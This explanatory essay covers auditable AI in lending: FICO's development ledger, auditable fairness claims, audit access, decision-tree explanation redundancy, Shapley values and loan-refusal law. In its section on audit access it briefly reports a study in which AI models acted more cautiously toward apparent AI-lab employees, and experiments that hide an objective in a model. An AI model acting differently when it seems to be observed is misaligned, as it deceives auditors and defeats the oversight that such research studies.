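# Auditable AI and the black-box problem: data provenance, traceable outputs and the limits of explanation

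## What it means for an AI system to be auditable

The black-box problem is the difficulty of saying why an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced a particular output when people can see only its inputs and outputs. For example, when a bank's software turns down a loan application, the applicant knows what she put on the form and what the decision was, but she cannot work out the reason from these, and the bank's own staff may not know it either. Work on auditable AI focuses on whether an outsider can check specific claims about the system against records and tests, and leaves open whether anyone can explain how the system reached its answer.

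The core of such a system is a model, a mathematical function that turns an input (a loan application) into an output (a score). The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure sets them using training data, which are examples whose patterns the model should reproduce, such as records of past loans and whether the borrowers repaid. A neural network is a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its parameters, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. A language model is, in current practice, a very large neural network that computes how likely each possible token (a word or part of one) is to come next in a given text. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

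Systems become black boxes for two reasons, secrecy and complexity. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a case of secrecy. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), does not disclose the formula or the weight it gives each factor. A court could order the company to disclose them. A large neural network is a case of complexity, and it stays opaque even to someone who has every parameter. The American credit-scoring company FICO says in its post *What Is Responsible AI?* that the equations are often straightforward and the hard part is finding an interpretation that a human can follow. Disclosure alone would not help much, because people cannot read a reason from billions of numbers.

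### Principles, transparency, explanation and audit

"Responsible AI" usually refers to stated principles for building and using AI, such as fairness, robustness and explainability. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes a widely cited set, in which *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* comes close to the subject of auditing. Under this principle, developers and operators should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art". A company could affirm all of this and still give an outsider nothing to test, because the principle doesn't specify any records, time period or threshold.

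Transparency is the availability of information about a system: its design, its data, how it makes decisions and where people use it. Explainability means making those workings understandable to a human. A small decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions, is explainable because a reader can follow an application down the branches. An audit is an independent check of a stated claim about a system against fixed criteria and evidence. A system is auditable if its properties and records make such a check possible.

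Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from transparency and explainability. They argue that an outsider can evaluate a system against predefined standards "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable", provided that documentation, data trails and logs exist. They add that transparency and explainability both help an auditor, which is surely true, but a system can be auditable or explainable without being both. An auditor can count how many women and how many men a lender approved without understanding its neural network. Conversely, a lender might use a decision tree simple enough for anyone to follow but keep no log of which version handled which application, so nobody could check its claims about last year's decisions.

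Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that transparency alone cannot justify trust in the most capable systems, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details confidential and because it takes expertise to interpret them.

COMPAS shows how these notions differ in practice. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, compared its scores with defendants' later criminal records. Among people who did not reoffend, the program had marked Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Northpointe disputed the charge of bias. Verma and colleagues treat the case as a failure of auditability, which seems half right. ProPublica was able to audit a claim about error rates without seeing the formula, but a defendant who wanted to check how the program had arrived at his own score had almost nothing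 to work with. A system can therefore be auditable for some claims and not for others.

### FICO's case for records made in advance

Scott Zoldi, FICO's chief analytics officer, has persistently promoted the phrase "auditable AI" in credit scoring. In his post *Beyond Responsible AI*, he acknowledges that the word "audit" suggests something done afterwards, but he wants developers to keep a prescribed record of their work while they build the model, before anyone uses it. He calls the alternative "haphazard, after-the-fact probing". A regulator, he writes, might ask what data went into the model and whether it resembles the customers the model will be used on, whether a governance team approved the variables, and whether there is a safer model to fall back on when the customers change.

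His reasons are partly practical. In the Global Finance interview *Managing Internal AI Innovators*, Zoldi recalls banks telling FICO that 70 to 80 percent of their AI models never went into production. Reviewers came in after a model was built and might find that the developers had not captured the relevant data or had skipped the ethics and stability tests. Sometimes the scientist who could have filled the gap had left. In 2017 FICO, with about 300 data scientists, began recording model development on a blockchain, a ledger that links each entry to the one before so that later changes can be detected. One scientist builds the model, another checks the work and a third approves it. Zoldi told American Banker in *Building new technology at FICO* that the ledger also includes mistakes, rejections and repairs.

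FICO's *More Than an Audit Trail* gives the most concrete example, which involves latent features, the intermediate quantities a model computes between its inputs and the score. Suppose the developers expect two of these features to be active together 1 percent of the time within a rolling one-hour window. Before release, they record in the ledger that any rate below 0.5 percent or above 1.2 percent triggers an alert. Anyone with the ledger and the production data can later check whether the system stayed within those bounds, and nobody can change the bounds afterward without being noticed.

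FICO sells such systems and holds a patent on the ledger, and its posts on auditable AI end by inviting readers to learn what the company can offer. FICO is also the only source for the reported benefits (fewer complaints, better models). All three scientists work for FICO, and the ledger shows that they followed FICO's standard. A company could keep a perfect record of complying with a poor standard, and sealing an entry does not make it true. The point about timing still holds, because some facts about how a model was built cannot be recovered if nobody writes them down at the time.

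The vocabulary is still not fully settled. One FICO post presents auditability as something beyond responsible AI, while another lists it as the fourth principle of responsible AI. Verma and colleagues also present it as something beyond responsible AI, in wording very close to FICO's.

### From "fair" to a claim that someone can check

Records can settle a claim only once someone has said which claim they bear on. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events, but it does not specify which records would settle a given claim. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) addresses this gap by defining when a claim about an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as sending email, is auditable. Most of the definition also applies to other AI systems. An auditable claim specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records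 required and who writes them, and a decision rule. The records must be obtainable, and all four elements must be in place before anyone reaches a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable, whatever records exist, because it specifies none of these elements.

Zhao's definition adapts a practice from accounting. In an assurance engagement, a practitioner examines a statement that someone else has made and reports whether the evidence supports it. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for engagements other than audits and reviews of past financial statements, the practitioner must ask before accepting the job whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence will be available. In Zhao's adaptation, the policy serves as the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence. The names of those who wrote the records matter because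 how far a record can be trusted depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

The auditor can reach one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. A verdict of undecidable means that a necessary record is missing, and the auditor then has to name that record. Zhao leaves out several parts of a professional audit, including sampling, the auditor's independence and materiality (how large an error has to be before it matters). The method is also untested on a real deployment.

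"Our lending model is fair" fails in the same way as "our agent is safe". It does not say fair by what measure, to whom, over which decisions, or what finding would prove it wrong. An invented lender could rewrite it like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "Our lending model is fair." |
| Policy and version | Fairness policy, version 2: women's approval rate divided by men's must be at least 0.80 |
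| Actions and period | All home-loan decisions by model version 4.1 on applications received from 1 January to 30 June 2026 |
| Records and writers | Intake log, including the applicant's sex (written by the application portal, which an outside firm runs); decision log (written by the lender's own system) |
| Decision rule | Supported if the ratio reaches 0.80 even when every missing decision on a woman's application counts as a refusal; contradicted if it stays below 0.80 even when every one counts as an approval; otherwise undecidable |

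The metric in the table is the disparate-impact ratio. Suppose the portal logged 4,000 applications from men, and the lender approved 2,400 of them, or 60 percent. The decision log records 1,000 decisions on applications from women, of which 490, or 49 percent, were approvals. The ratio is 0.49 / 0.60, about 0.82, and the claim seems to pass. But the portal logged 1,040 applications from women, so 40 decisions are missing. If all 40 were refusals, the women's approval rate falls to 490 / 1,040 and the ratio to 0.79, and the claim fails. If all 40 were approvals, the ratio is 0.85 and the claim passes. The auditor can't reach a verdict from these records but can say exactly what evidence would settle it. If the log showed 440 approvals instead of 490, the ratio would be only 0.77 even if all 40 missing decisions were approvals, so the records would contradict the claim despite being incomplete.

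Zhao's paper mainly concerns claims that every action met a policy, which one proven exception can disprove. A single refusal cannot disprove a claim about a rate, such as this one, so the auditor needs nearly complete records to confirm or reject it. The lender also needs to know each applicant's sex. A firm that never collects this information, perhaps because it wants to be fair, has no records that anyone could use to test the claim.

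Leaving a sensitive attribute out of a model does not guarantee an acceptable ratio, either. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared several models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The simplest, an interpretable logistic regression, used none of the sensitive attributes, but its ratio for the disadvantaged group was still only 0.67. A neural network predicted default more accurately but had a lower ratio, 0.58. Reweighting the training examples raised the ratio to 0.85 with a small loss of accuracy. The interpretable model fails the 0.80 standard, which is another reason not to treat explainability as a substitute for the other principles.

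This does not settle what fairness is. A critic could say that the lender should compare only applicants who would have repaid, a measure statisticians call equal opportunity. The lender might pass one test and fail the other. The rewriting exposes this disagreement, which the word "fair" had hidden.

### Who audits, when, and with what access

An internal audit team works for the company that built or runs the system. It has easy access to code and data and can have problems fixed before release, but companies seldom publish the results, and Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard such audits as independent. External auditors include specialist firms, researchers, journalists and, in the EU, the "notified bodies" that member states designate to assess certain high-risk systems. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) calls for a credible checker with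 little stake in the result. Brundage and colleagues criticize companies for "checking their own homework" and want new ways of paying auditors, so that an outside firm depends less on the company it examines. An internal unit with real power and independence may still do useful work. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, would prefer to call checks by the product team itself evaluations rather than audits.

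A company under financial audit must hand over its data, but most AI audits are done from outside without the company's cooperation, as the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa points out in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026). This has begun to change at the largest developers. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that it sets no date for finishing the work.

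There is no agreement yet on what these embedded auditors should do. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet defines a rigorous AI audit. Embedding auditors also carries a risk, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

The timing of an audit matters because systems change. Auditors who examine a system before deployment can stop a harmful product from reaching anyone, but they have to guess how people will use it. If they wait until afterwards, they can examine what the system did, but it may already have harmed some people. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company updates its model, and they want findings to lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. This is why the lender's table includes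 the model version and dates.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access to an AI system. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to the system and study the outputs, for example by submitting two loan applications that differ only in the postcode. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the parameters of a neural network) and the intermediate values it computes, and train the model further to see what changes. Grey-box access gives a partial view of these internals. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

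One kind of access cannot substitute for another. An auditor who has all of a model's weights still cannot examine its training data. To check the home-loan claim, an auditor needs only outside-the-box records, in this case two logs and a count, so the claim can be auditable even while the network behind it remains unexplained.

Researchers disagree about how much black-box access can reveal. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat it as the minimum any auditor needs, because it yields evidence about the specific system and is easy to repeat. They also argue that its results necessarily reflect how the system behaves in practice. That claim now looks too strong. Krywko reports an August 2026 study by the research lab Transluce in which leading models behaved somewhat differently depending on who they appeared to be dealing with. The effects were small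 on average, but answers to apparent AI-lab employees tended to be more cautious. Casper and colleagues had already argued that there are too many possible inputs to test, that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning stays biased, and that a developer who knows the test cases can tune the model to them. Researchers have since tested the value of access experimentally by hiding an objective in a language model and giving rival teams different levels of access to it.

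### Whether audits bring accountability

Diakopoulos raises the main objection to expecting much from audits. They produce information, but accountability depends on whether a court, a regulator, the press or some other forum understands that information and acts on it. He adds that some of AI's effects on society are unsuited to auditing because they become visible only over long periods.

The history of SABRE, a booking system for travel agents that American Airlines developed in 1960, supports his view. Rival airlines noticed their flights going missing from the search results and compiled data on the pattern, in what Metaxa describes as one of the earliest known AI audits. When the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983, American's president replied, in effect, that of course the system favoured American, since that was why the company had built it. By then the facts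 were hardly in dispute, and the practice became illegal because a regulator with the power to ban it eventually did so. In the case of COMPAS, the Wisconsin Supreme Court instead let judges go on using the scores, with a warning that no decision should rest on them alone.

The reply to Diakopoulos is that without records, people lack the evidence to contest a decision. An applicant whom a lender has refused can object to its statement of principles, but she cannot show that the lender broke them, and often the lender cannot show that it followed them. Discussing challenges to automated decisions under EU law in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot observes that the organisation with the duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A regulator with the home-loan table could demand the specific 40 decisions that are missing. If the decision rule is agreed in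 advance, the lender also cannot use the familiar defence that the auditor chose the test to suit the result.

That reply doesn't fully answer the objection. It shows that records are necessary for holding anyone to account, which Diakopoulos never denied. The four-part definition doesn't require anyone to act on a contradicted claim. It also doesn't stop a lender from setting the threshold at 0.50, or from publishing only the one comparison it expects to pass.

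## A loan refusal traced through decision trees

The path through a decision tree can differ from the reason for the decision, even though decision trees should be the easiest models to audit. A small invented case shows this.

Suppose a lender records three facts about each applicant. A is true if she uses more than 80 percent of her credit-card limit, B if she has made two or more late payments, and C if her income is under 30,000. The lender's policy is to refuse if B is true, or if A and C are both true. The applicant in this case has A and B but not C. The lender's software applies the policy through the following tree, which has A at the top:

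```
A: card use over 80% of the limit?
├─ yes → B: two or more late payments?
│        ├─ yes → REFUSE   (this applicant)
│        └─ no  → C: income under 30,000?
│                 ├─ yes → REFUSE
│                 └─ no  → approve
└─ no  → B: two or more late payments?
         ├─ yes → REFUSE
         └─ no  → approve
```

Her application takes the "yes" branch at A and again at B, and is refused without any check of her income. An auditor who has the tree, her three facts and the decision log can repeat these steps in seconds and confirm that the software followed the policy. If the lender copies the path into a letter, she will learn that it refused her because of her high card use and late payments.

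That letter would mislead her, because she could spend a year paying down her card and still be refused. If her card use had been low, her late payments would have led to a refusal on the other branch too. B alone is a sufficient reason, meaning a smallest set of facts that fixes the decision whatever the other facts in the case are. A is on her path only because that question is at the top of the tree.

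### Paths that are longer than the reason

This flaw is common. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) checked 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers, and every one had at least one path with an unnecessary condition. These redundant paths made up 11 to 80 percent of the paths in each tree. They also trained trees on 67 public datasets. On average, 32.1 percent of paths were redundant in trees built with Interpretable AI, a tool designed to produce readable trees, and 46.9 percent in those built with the older ITI. On a lending dataset, 73 percent of the paths in the Interpretable AI tree were redundant, and about a quarter of the conditions on those paths were unnecessary. In four published trees that other researchers had optimised to be small and accurate, 55 to 75 percent of the paths were redundant.

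In the invented tree, four of the five paths contain a condition that could be removed without changing the decision. Moving B to the top would fix this applicant's path, but no rearrangement can fix them all, because each applicant follows exactly one path, while an applicant with all three facts against her meets both sufficient reasons for refusal (B, and A with C). Izza and colleagues prove that only a narrow class of policies can be represented by a tree with no redundant conditions. For example, if a lender refuses anyone who shows at least one of ten warning signs, every accurate tree will contain a path with nine redundant "no" answers before the "yes" that leads to refusal.

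The unnecessary conditions are easy to remove. The algorithm takes the facts on a path one at a time, lets each vary freely, and checks whether any leaf with a different decision has become reachable. If so, it keeps the fact; otherwise, it drops it. For this applicant, it frees A first and drops it, because every path with B still true leads to refusal. When it frees B as well, an approval becomes reachable, so it keeps B. With Interpretable AI's trees, this process took 0.06 seconds per tree on average, compared with 70 seconds to train one.

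Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. But a path with an unnecessary condition is still a true record of what the software did, and an auditor checking whether it ran correctly needs the whole path. The percentages are shares of paths, not people, so we can't tell from them how many real refusal letters would contain a needless reason.

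A harder problem is that a decision can have several sufficient reasons. In one of the deeper trees in the study, a single path of ten conditions had 39 of them, each two to four conditions long. It can matter which one the applicant is told. Suppose A, B and C are all true of another applicant. A letter that mentions only B would be correct, but if she clears up her late payments and reapplies, A and C will still lead to a refusal. A contrastive explanation, which gives a smallest set of facts whose change could reverse the decision, would help her more. Her set is B together with either A or C, while the original applicant's is B alone.

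### Hundreds of trees added together

Lenders can often predict defaults better with gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees. Training starts from one constant score for everybody. The procedure calculates how far that score is off for each past borrower, fits a small tree to those errors, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the score. It then fits another tree to the errors that remain, often repeating this several hundred times. Each tree ends in numbers instead of decisions, and with 500 trees the final score is:

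```
score = constant + rate × (tree 1 + tree 2 + … + tree 500)
```

The lender refuses if the score is above a cutoff. If each tree is six questions deep, an application goes through up to 3,000 yes-or-no tests. An auditor can replay all of them, add up the numbers from the 500 trees and compare the total with the score in the lender's log. Checking whether model version 4.1 produced a particular score is therefore as easy as it was for the single tree.

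No single path among the 500 is the reason for the refusal. One tree may add 0.02 to the score because of the late payments, and another may subtract 0.01 because the applicant has had the same account for ten years. The lender could usually delete any one tree without changing the decision. Printing every path would give the applicant a complete record but would not help her understand why she was refused.

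A boosted model still has sufficient reasons, but finding them takes far more work. With one tree, the algorithm only has to check whether an approval leaf has become reachable. With 500, it has to check whether any combination of leaves adds up to a score below the cutoff, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of trees. Izza and colleagues note that computing explanations of this kind is hard for several types of model. In practice, people usually use feature attribution instead, which scores how much each input contributed to one output.

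### Shapley values and TreeSHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. When it serves as a feature attribution, the players are the facts about the applicant. The formula for fact i, as given by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, is:

```
φ(i) = Σ  [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ]  ×  [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

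(the sum runs over every set S of facts that does not contain i)
```

Here n is the number of facts and |S| is the number in the set S. v(S) is the model's average output when the facts in S have this applicant's values and the remaining facts vary as they do among applicants in general. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the facts in S come before i. The Shapley value is thus the change in v(S) when fact i is added to S, averaged over all orderings of the facts.

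We can apply this to the invented case by counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and assuming that A, B and C are independent and each true half the time. Before anything is known about an applicant, the expected output is 5/8, because half of all applicants have B and a quarter of the rest have both A and C. If B is known to be true, the output is 1 whatever A and C are. Knowing only that A is true gives an expected output of 3/4, and knowing that C is false gives 1/2, whether or not A is known. The table shows how much each fact changes the expected output in each of the six orders.

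| Order | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +1/8 | +1/4 | 0 |
| A, C, B | +1/8 | +1/2 | −1/4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | +3/8 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | +3/8 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | +1/2 | −1/8 |
| C, B, A | 0 | +1/2 | −1/8 |
| **Average** | **1/24** | **10/24** | **−2/24** |

The averages sum to 9/24, which is the distance from 5/8 to 1. B rightly gets most of the credit, but A gets 1/24 even though this applicant's card use made no difference to her refusal. All of that credit comes from the two orders that begin with A, because high card use makes a refusal more likely for someone whose late payments are still unknown. Her own late payments are known, so this part of the attribution describes other applicants.

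Working through every set of facts soon becomes impractical, because 30 inputs have about a billion subsets. Lundberg and colleagues solved this problem for trees with TreeSHAP, an algorithm described in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018). As it moves down a tree, TreeSHAP tracks what proportion of all the subsets, grouped by size, would end up in each leaf, so it doesn't have to run the subsets one by one. It can also treat each tree separately, because an input's Shapley value for a sum of trees is the sum of its values for the individual trees.

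For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, the method's running time grows in proportion to T × L × D². According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), earlier exact methods needed time proportional to T × L × M × 2^M for M inputs. With 500 trees of 64 leaves, a depth of six and 30 inputs, the method takes roughly 1.2 million steps, compared with a million billion for the earlier ones, ignoring constant factors. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduced the D² to D.

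TreeSHAP's values are exact only for the chosen v, and it offers two choices. The path-dependent version fills in unknown facts by weighting each branch by the share of training applicants who followed it. The interventional version fills them in from a reference dataset, ignoring any link with the known facts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the two versions give different attributions whenever inputs are correlated.

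The difference can be large. Suppose that 90 percent of applicants with high card use also have late payments, compared with 10 percent of the others, and the rest of the example is unchanged. The interventional version then gives A 0.075 and B 0.45. The path-dependent version gives A about 0.21 and B about 0.28, because high card use now strongly predicts late payments. The model, the applicant and the decision are the same, but card use is a minor factor in the first explanation and matters almost as much as late payments in the second. An auditor therefore needs a record of which version the lender used and any reference data it relied on.

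Létoffé and colleagues object to the method itself. They present a small tree with three inputs in which the first alone determines the prediction. That input scores 0, while the two irrelevant inputs score 0.083 and −0.5. As in the loan example, this happens because the averages include cases that have no bearing on the prediction. *The Explanation Game* (2025) gives further examples, with leaf values chosen so that the influential inputs score exactly zero. These examples prove that the scores can mislead, but they don't show how often that happens with real lending models.

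Shapley values measure how each fact shifts expectations about the output, and 1/24 seems to be the right measure of that for A, but it doesn't help an applicant who reads the scores as reasons. Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the formula and replacing v with a function that uses sufficient reasons. In the simplest version, a set of facts is worth 1 if it guarantees the refusal and 0 if it does not. B then gets all the credit in the loan example and A gets none. But this requires working out which sets guarantee the refusal, which is the hard problem that led lenders to use attribution in the first place.

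### Models designed to be easier to explain

A lender can avoid some of these difficulties by training the model with a monotonic constraint, a rule that lets the score move in only one direction as an input rises. The lender might require, for example, that an additional late payment never lowers the estimated risk, other things being equal. The training procedure then rejects any split that would break the rule. An auditor can verify that the rule holds for all possible applicants, not just a sample, by checking each tree separately. If no tree's output falls as late payments increase, the sum of the outputs cannot fall either.

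Constraints on every input also make sufficient reasons quick to find, even with hundreds of trees. To test whether B is enough for a refusal, the auditor keeps B true, sets every other input to its most favourable value and runs the model once. If even this best case ends in a refusal, B is sufficient. Some inputs don't suit a constraint, though. For example, having no credit cards and having twelve might both be signs of risk. Constraints also don't remove redundancy. The small loan tree already satisfies them for A, B and C, but A is still on the applicant's path and has a Shapley value of 1/24.

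Another option is an additive model, in which each input contributes separately to the score. The explainable boosting machine, a model type from Microsoft Research, does this by boosting with trees that each use only one input, taking the inputs in turn. All the trees for late payments then merge into a single curve, which shows how many points each number of late payments adds. Anyone can print the curves and look up an applicant's points. Designers can also include a few terms that combine two inputs, though these make the model somewhat harder to read.

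The invented lender's policy fits this form exactly, with 2 points for B, 1 each for A and C, and refusal at 2 or more. The applicant has 3 points, 2 from her late payments and 1 from her card use. This is a complete and accurate account of her score, with no averaging over other people, but it doesn't show which facts were the reason for the refusal. The lender still has to compare her points with the cutoff to see that her late payments (B) were enough without her card use.

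### What a refused applicant is owed

US law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal but is loose about how they choose them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific principal reasons. Telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Lenders usually meet this duty with reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "delinquent past or present credit obligations".

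Under the regulation's official commentary, a lender may choose the reasons by more than one method. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. For an additive score, that difference is also the factor's interventional Shapley value. If A, B and C are each true half the time, the applicant is 1 point worse than average on late payments, half a point worse on card use and half a point better on income. A lender using this method could list her card use as the second reason, although it made no difference to the decision.

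FICO lists "accurate reason codes" among the things a regulator might ask about, but "accurate" needs a definition, as "fair" did. A lender could claim that every reason in its letters belongs to at least one sufficient reason for that refusal. A single letter listing A for this applicant would disprove the claim. If the lender claimed only to list the factors on which applicants were furthest from the average, the same letter could be consistent with that claim.

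The position of lenders that use complex models has become less clear since 2025. In a May 2022 statement, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the accompanying circular covered models so opaque that the lender itself could not identify the reasons. Another circular, printed in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), dealt with lenders that pick a reason from the sample form when it doesn't accurately describe the case.

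The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that the bureau withdrew multiple guidance items on AI-based credit refusals at the same time. But the bureau said the withdrawals were "not necessarily final", as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

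In April 2026 the bureau amended Regulation B through a final rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), but did not change the notice requirement in section 1002.9. A lender whose model has 500 trees must still give specific reasons, but it no longer has the bureau's guidance on how to apply the requirement to such a model.

The 2026 rule made a bigger change to claims about fairness. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) gives its effective date as 21 July. Since then, the regulation has stated that the Act does not provide for the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its unequal results. An approval-rate ratio like the one in the home-loan example can still show whether a lender kept its own promise, but under this regulation a low ratio is no longer a violation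 in itself. Home loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court has allowed claims about unequal effects. The rule may not last. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged it in federal court on 29 October.

The leading EU case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how the assessment worked. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C‑203/22) that EU data protection law lets her demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.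 According to the CJEU's press release, the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

The court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, which rules out sending the loan applicant 500 printed paths. The court suggested that a company might instead tell a person how far different data about them would have changed the result. This is close to a contrastive explanation. The applicant could be told in one sentence that she would have got the loan with fewer than two late payments, which a list of Shapley values would not tell her.

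According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Someone outside the company can therefore examine the full model even if the applicant cannot.

Colorado's approach is more modest but may be more useful to some applicants. From 1 January 2027, banks there will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's newly adopted rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). If the applicant in the invented case had exactly two late payments on file and one was a clerical error,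 she could spot the error without an explanation of the tree. Once the lender corrected it, B would be false and the same tree would approve her.

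## The same loan refusal from a neural network

The invented lender could also apply its policy with a neural network. If each fact counts as 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, a network with a single hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the output) is enough:

```
h = max(0, A + C − 1)
refuse if B + h ≥ 1
```

The unit h equals 1 for someone with both high card use and a low income, and 0 for everyone else. The refused applicant has A and B but not C, so h is max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0, the total is 1, and the network refuses her. This network is easy to read because someone chose its numbers so that h would match one clause of the policy. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) builds "and" in the same way, and uses similar units for "or" and "not" to turn any logical rule into a network.

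The lender can log every number in this calculation, and could do the same for a network with millions of parameters. An auditor could then replay the calculation, as with the trees, allowing for tiny rounding differences between machines. Explaining why the calculation produced that score is much harder.

### Why a trained network resists reading

Nobody writes the parameters of a real network by hand. Training starts from random numbers and repeatedly shifts all of them a little in whatever direction reduces the error on past loans. Only the outputs count towards that error, so nothing pushes a unit to match a clause of the policy. Training might produce something like this scrambled network:

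```
u = max(0, 0.7A + 0.9B − 0.1)
v = max(0, 1.1B + 0.8C − 0.2)
refuse if u + v ≥ 1
```

It makes the same decision as the hand-written network for all eight possible applicants.

| Facts that are true | h | B + h | u | v | u + v | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | approve |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | approve |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | approve |
| A, C | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | refuse |
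| B | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | refuse |
| A, B (this applicant) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | refuse |
| B, C | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 | refuse |
| A, B, C | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.2 | refuse |

No single unit represents "high card use and low income". The network applies that rule only because 0.6 is below the cutoff and 0.6 + 0.6 is above it. Late payments feed into both units. A reader could still work out the policy by testing all eight possible applicants, but 30 yes-or-no facts allow about a billion, and most real inputs are amounts, which can take many more than two values.

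The parameters are not unique either. Doubling every number inside u and halving the weight on u afterwards changes no output. Reordering the units in a layer also changes no output, and 100 units have about 10^158 possible orders. Two networks trained from different random starts can therefore agree on every applicant and have no parameters in common, so an auditor cannot check a network by comparing its numbers with those of a reference copy. Researchers can sometimes find patterns spread over many units, mostly in language models, but this falls far short of reading a lending policy from a network.

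Shapley values don't help with this. They are calculated only from a model's outputs for various inputs, and if a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, those outputs are identical for the tree and both networks. The Shapley values are therefore identical too, so they can't show whether the tree, the hand-written network or the scrambled one made the decision.

In practice the values usually describe the score, which *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes as the standard approach. Card use then gets 0.125 and late payments 0.5 in the hand-written network, compared with about 0.34 and 0.91 in the scrambled one. Card use matters a quarter as much as late payments in the first explanation and more than a third as much in the second, although both networks would treat every applicant the same. An auditor needs to know which output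 the lender was explaining.

### The cost of checking a reason

Her late payments alone are still a sufficient reason for the refusal, because sufficiency also depends only on inputs and outputs. However, the work needed to confirm this changes. Barceló and colleagues compared the work needed to answer this question and three related ones for models with yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A points score adds up weighted facts and compares the total with a cutoff.

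| Question | Decision tree | Points score | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts fix the decision? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Could changing at most k facts reverse it? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer of her facts fix it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many applicants with these facts get a given decision? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

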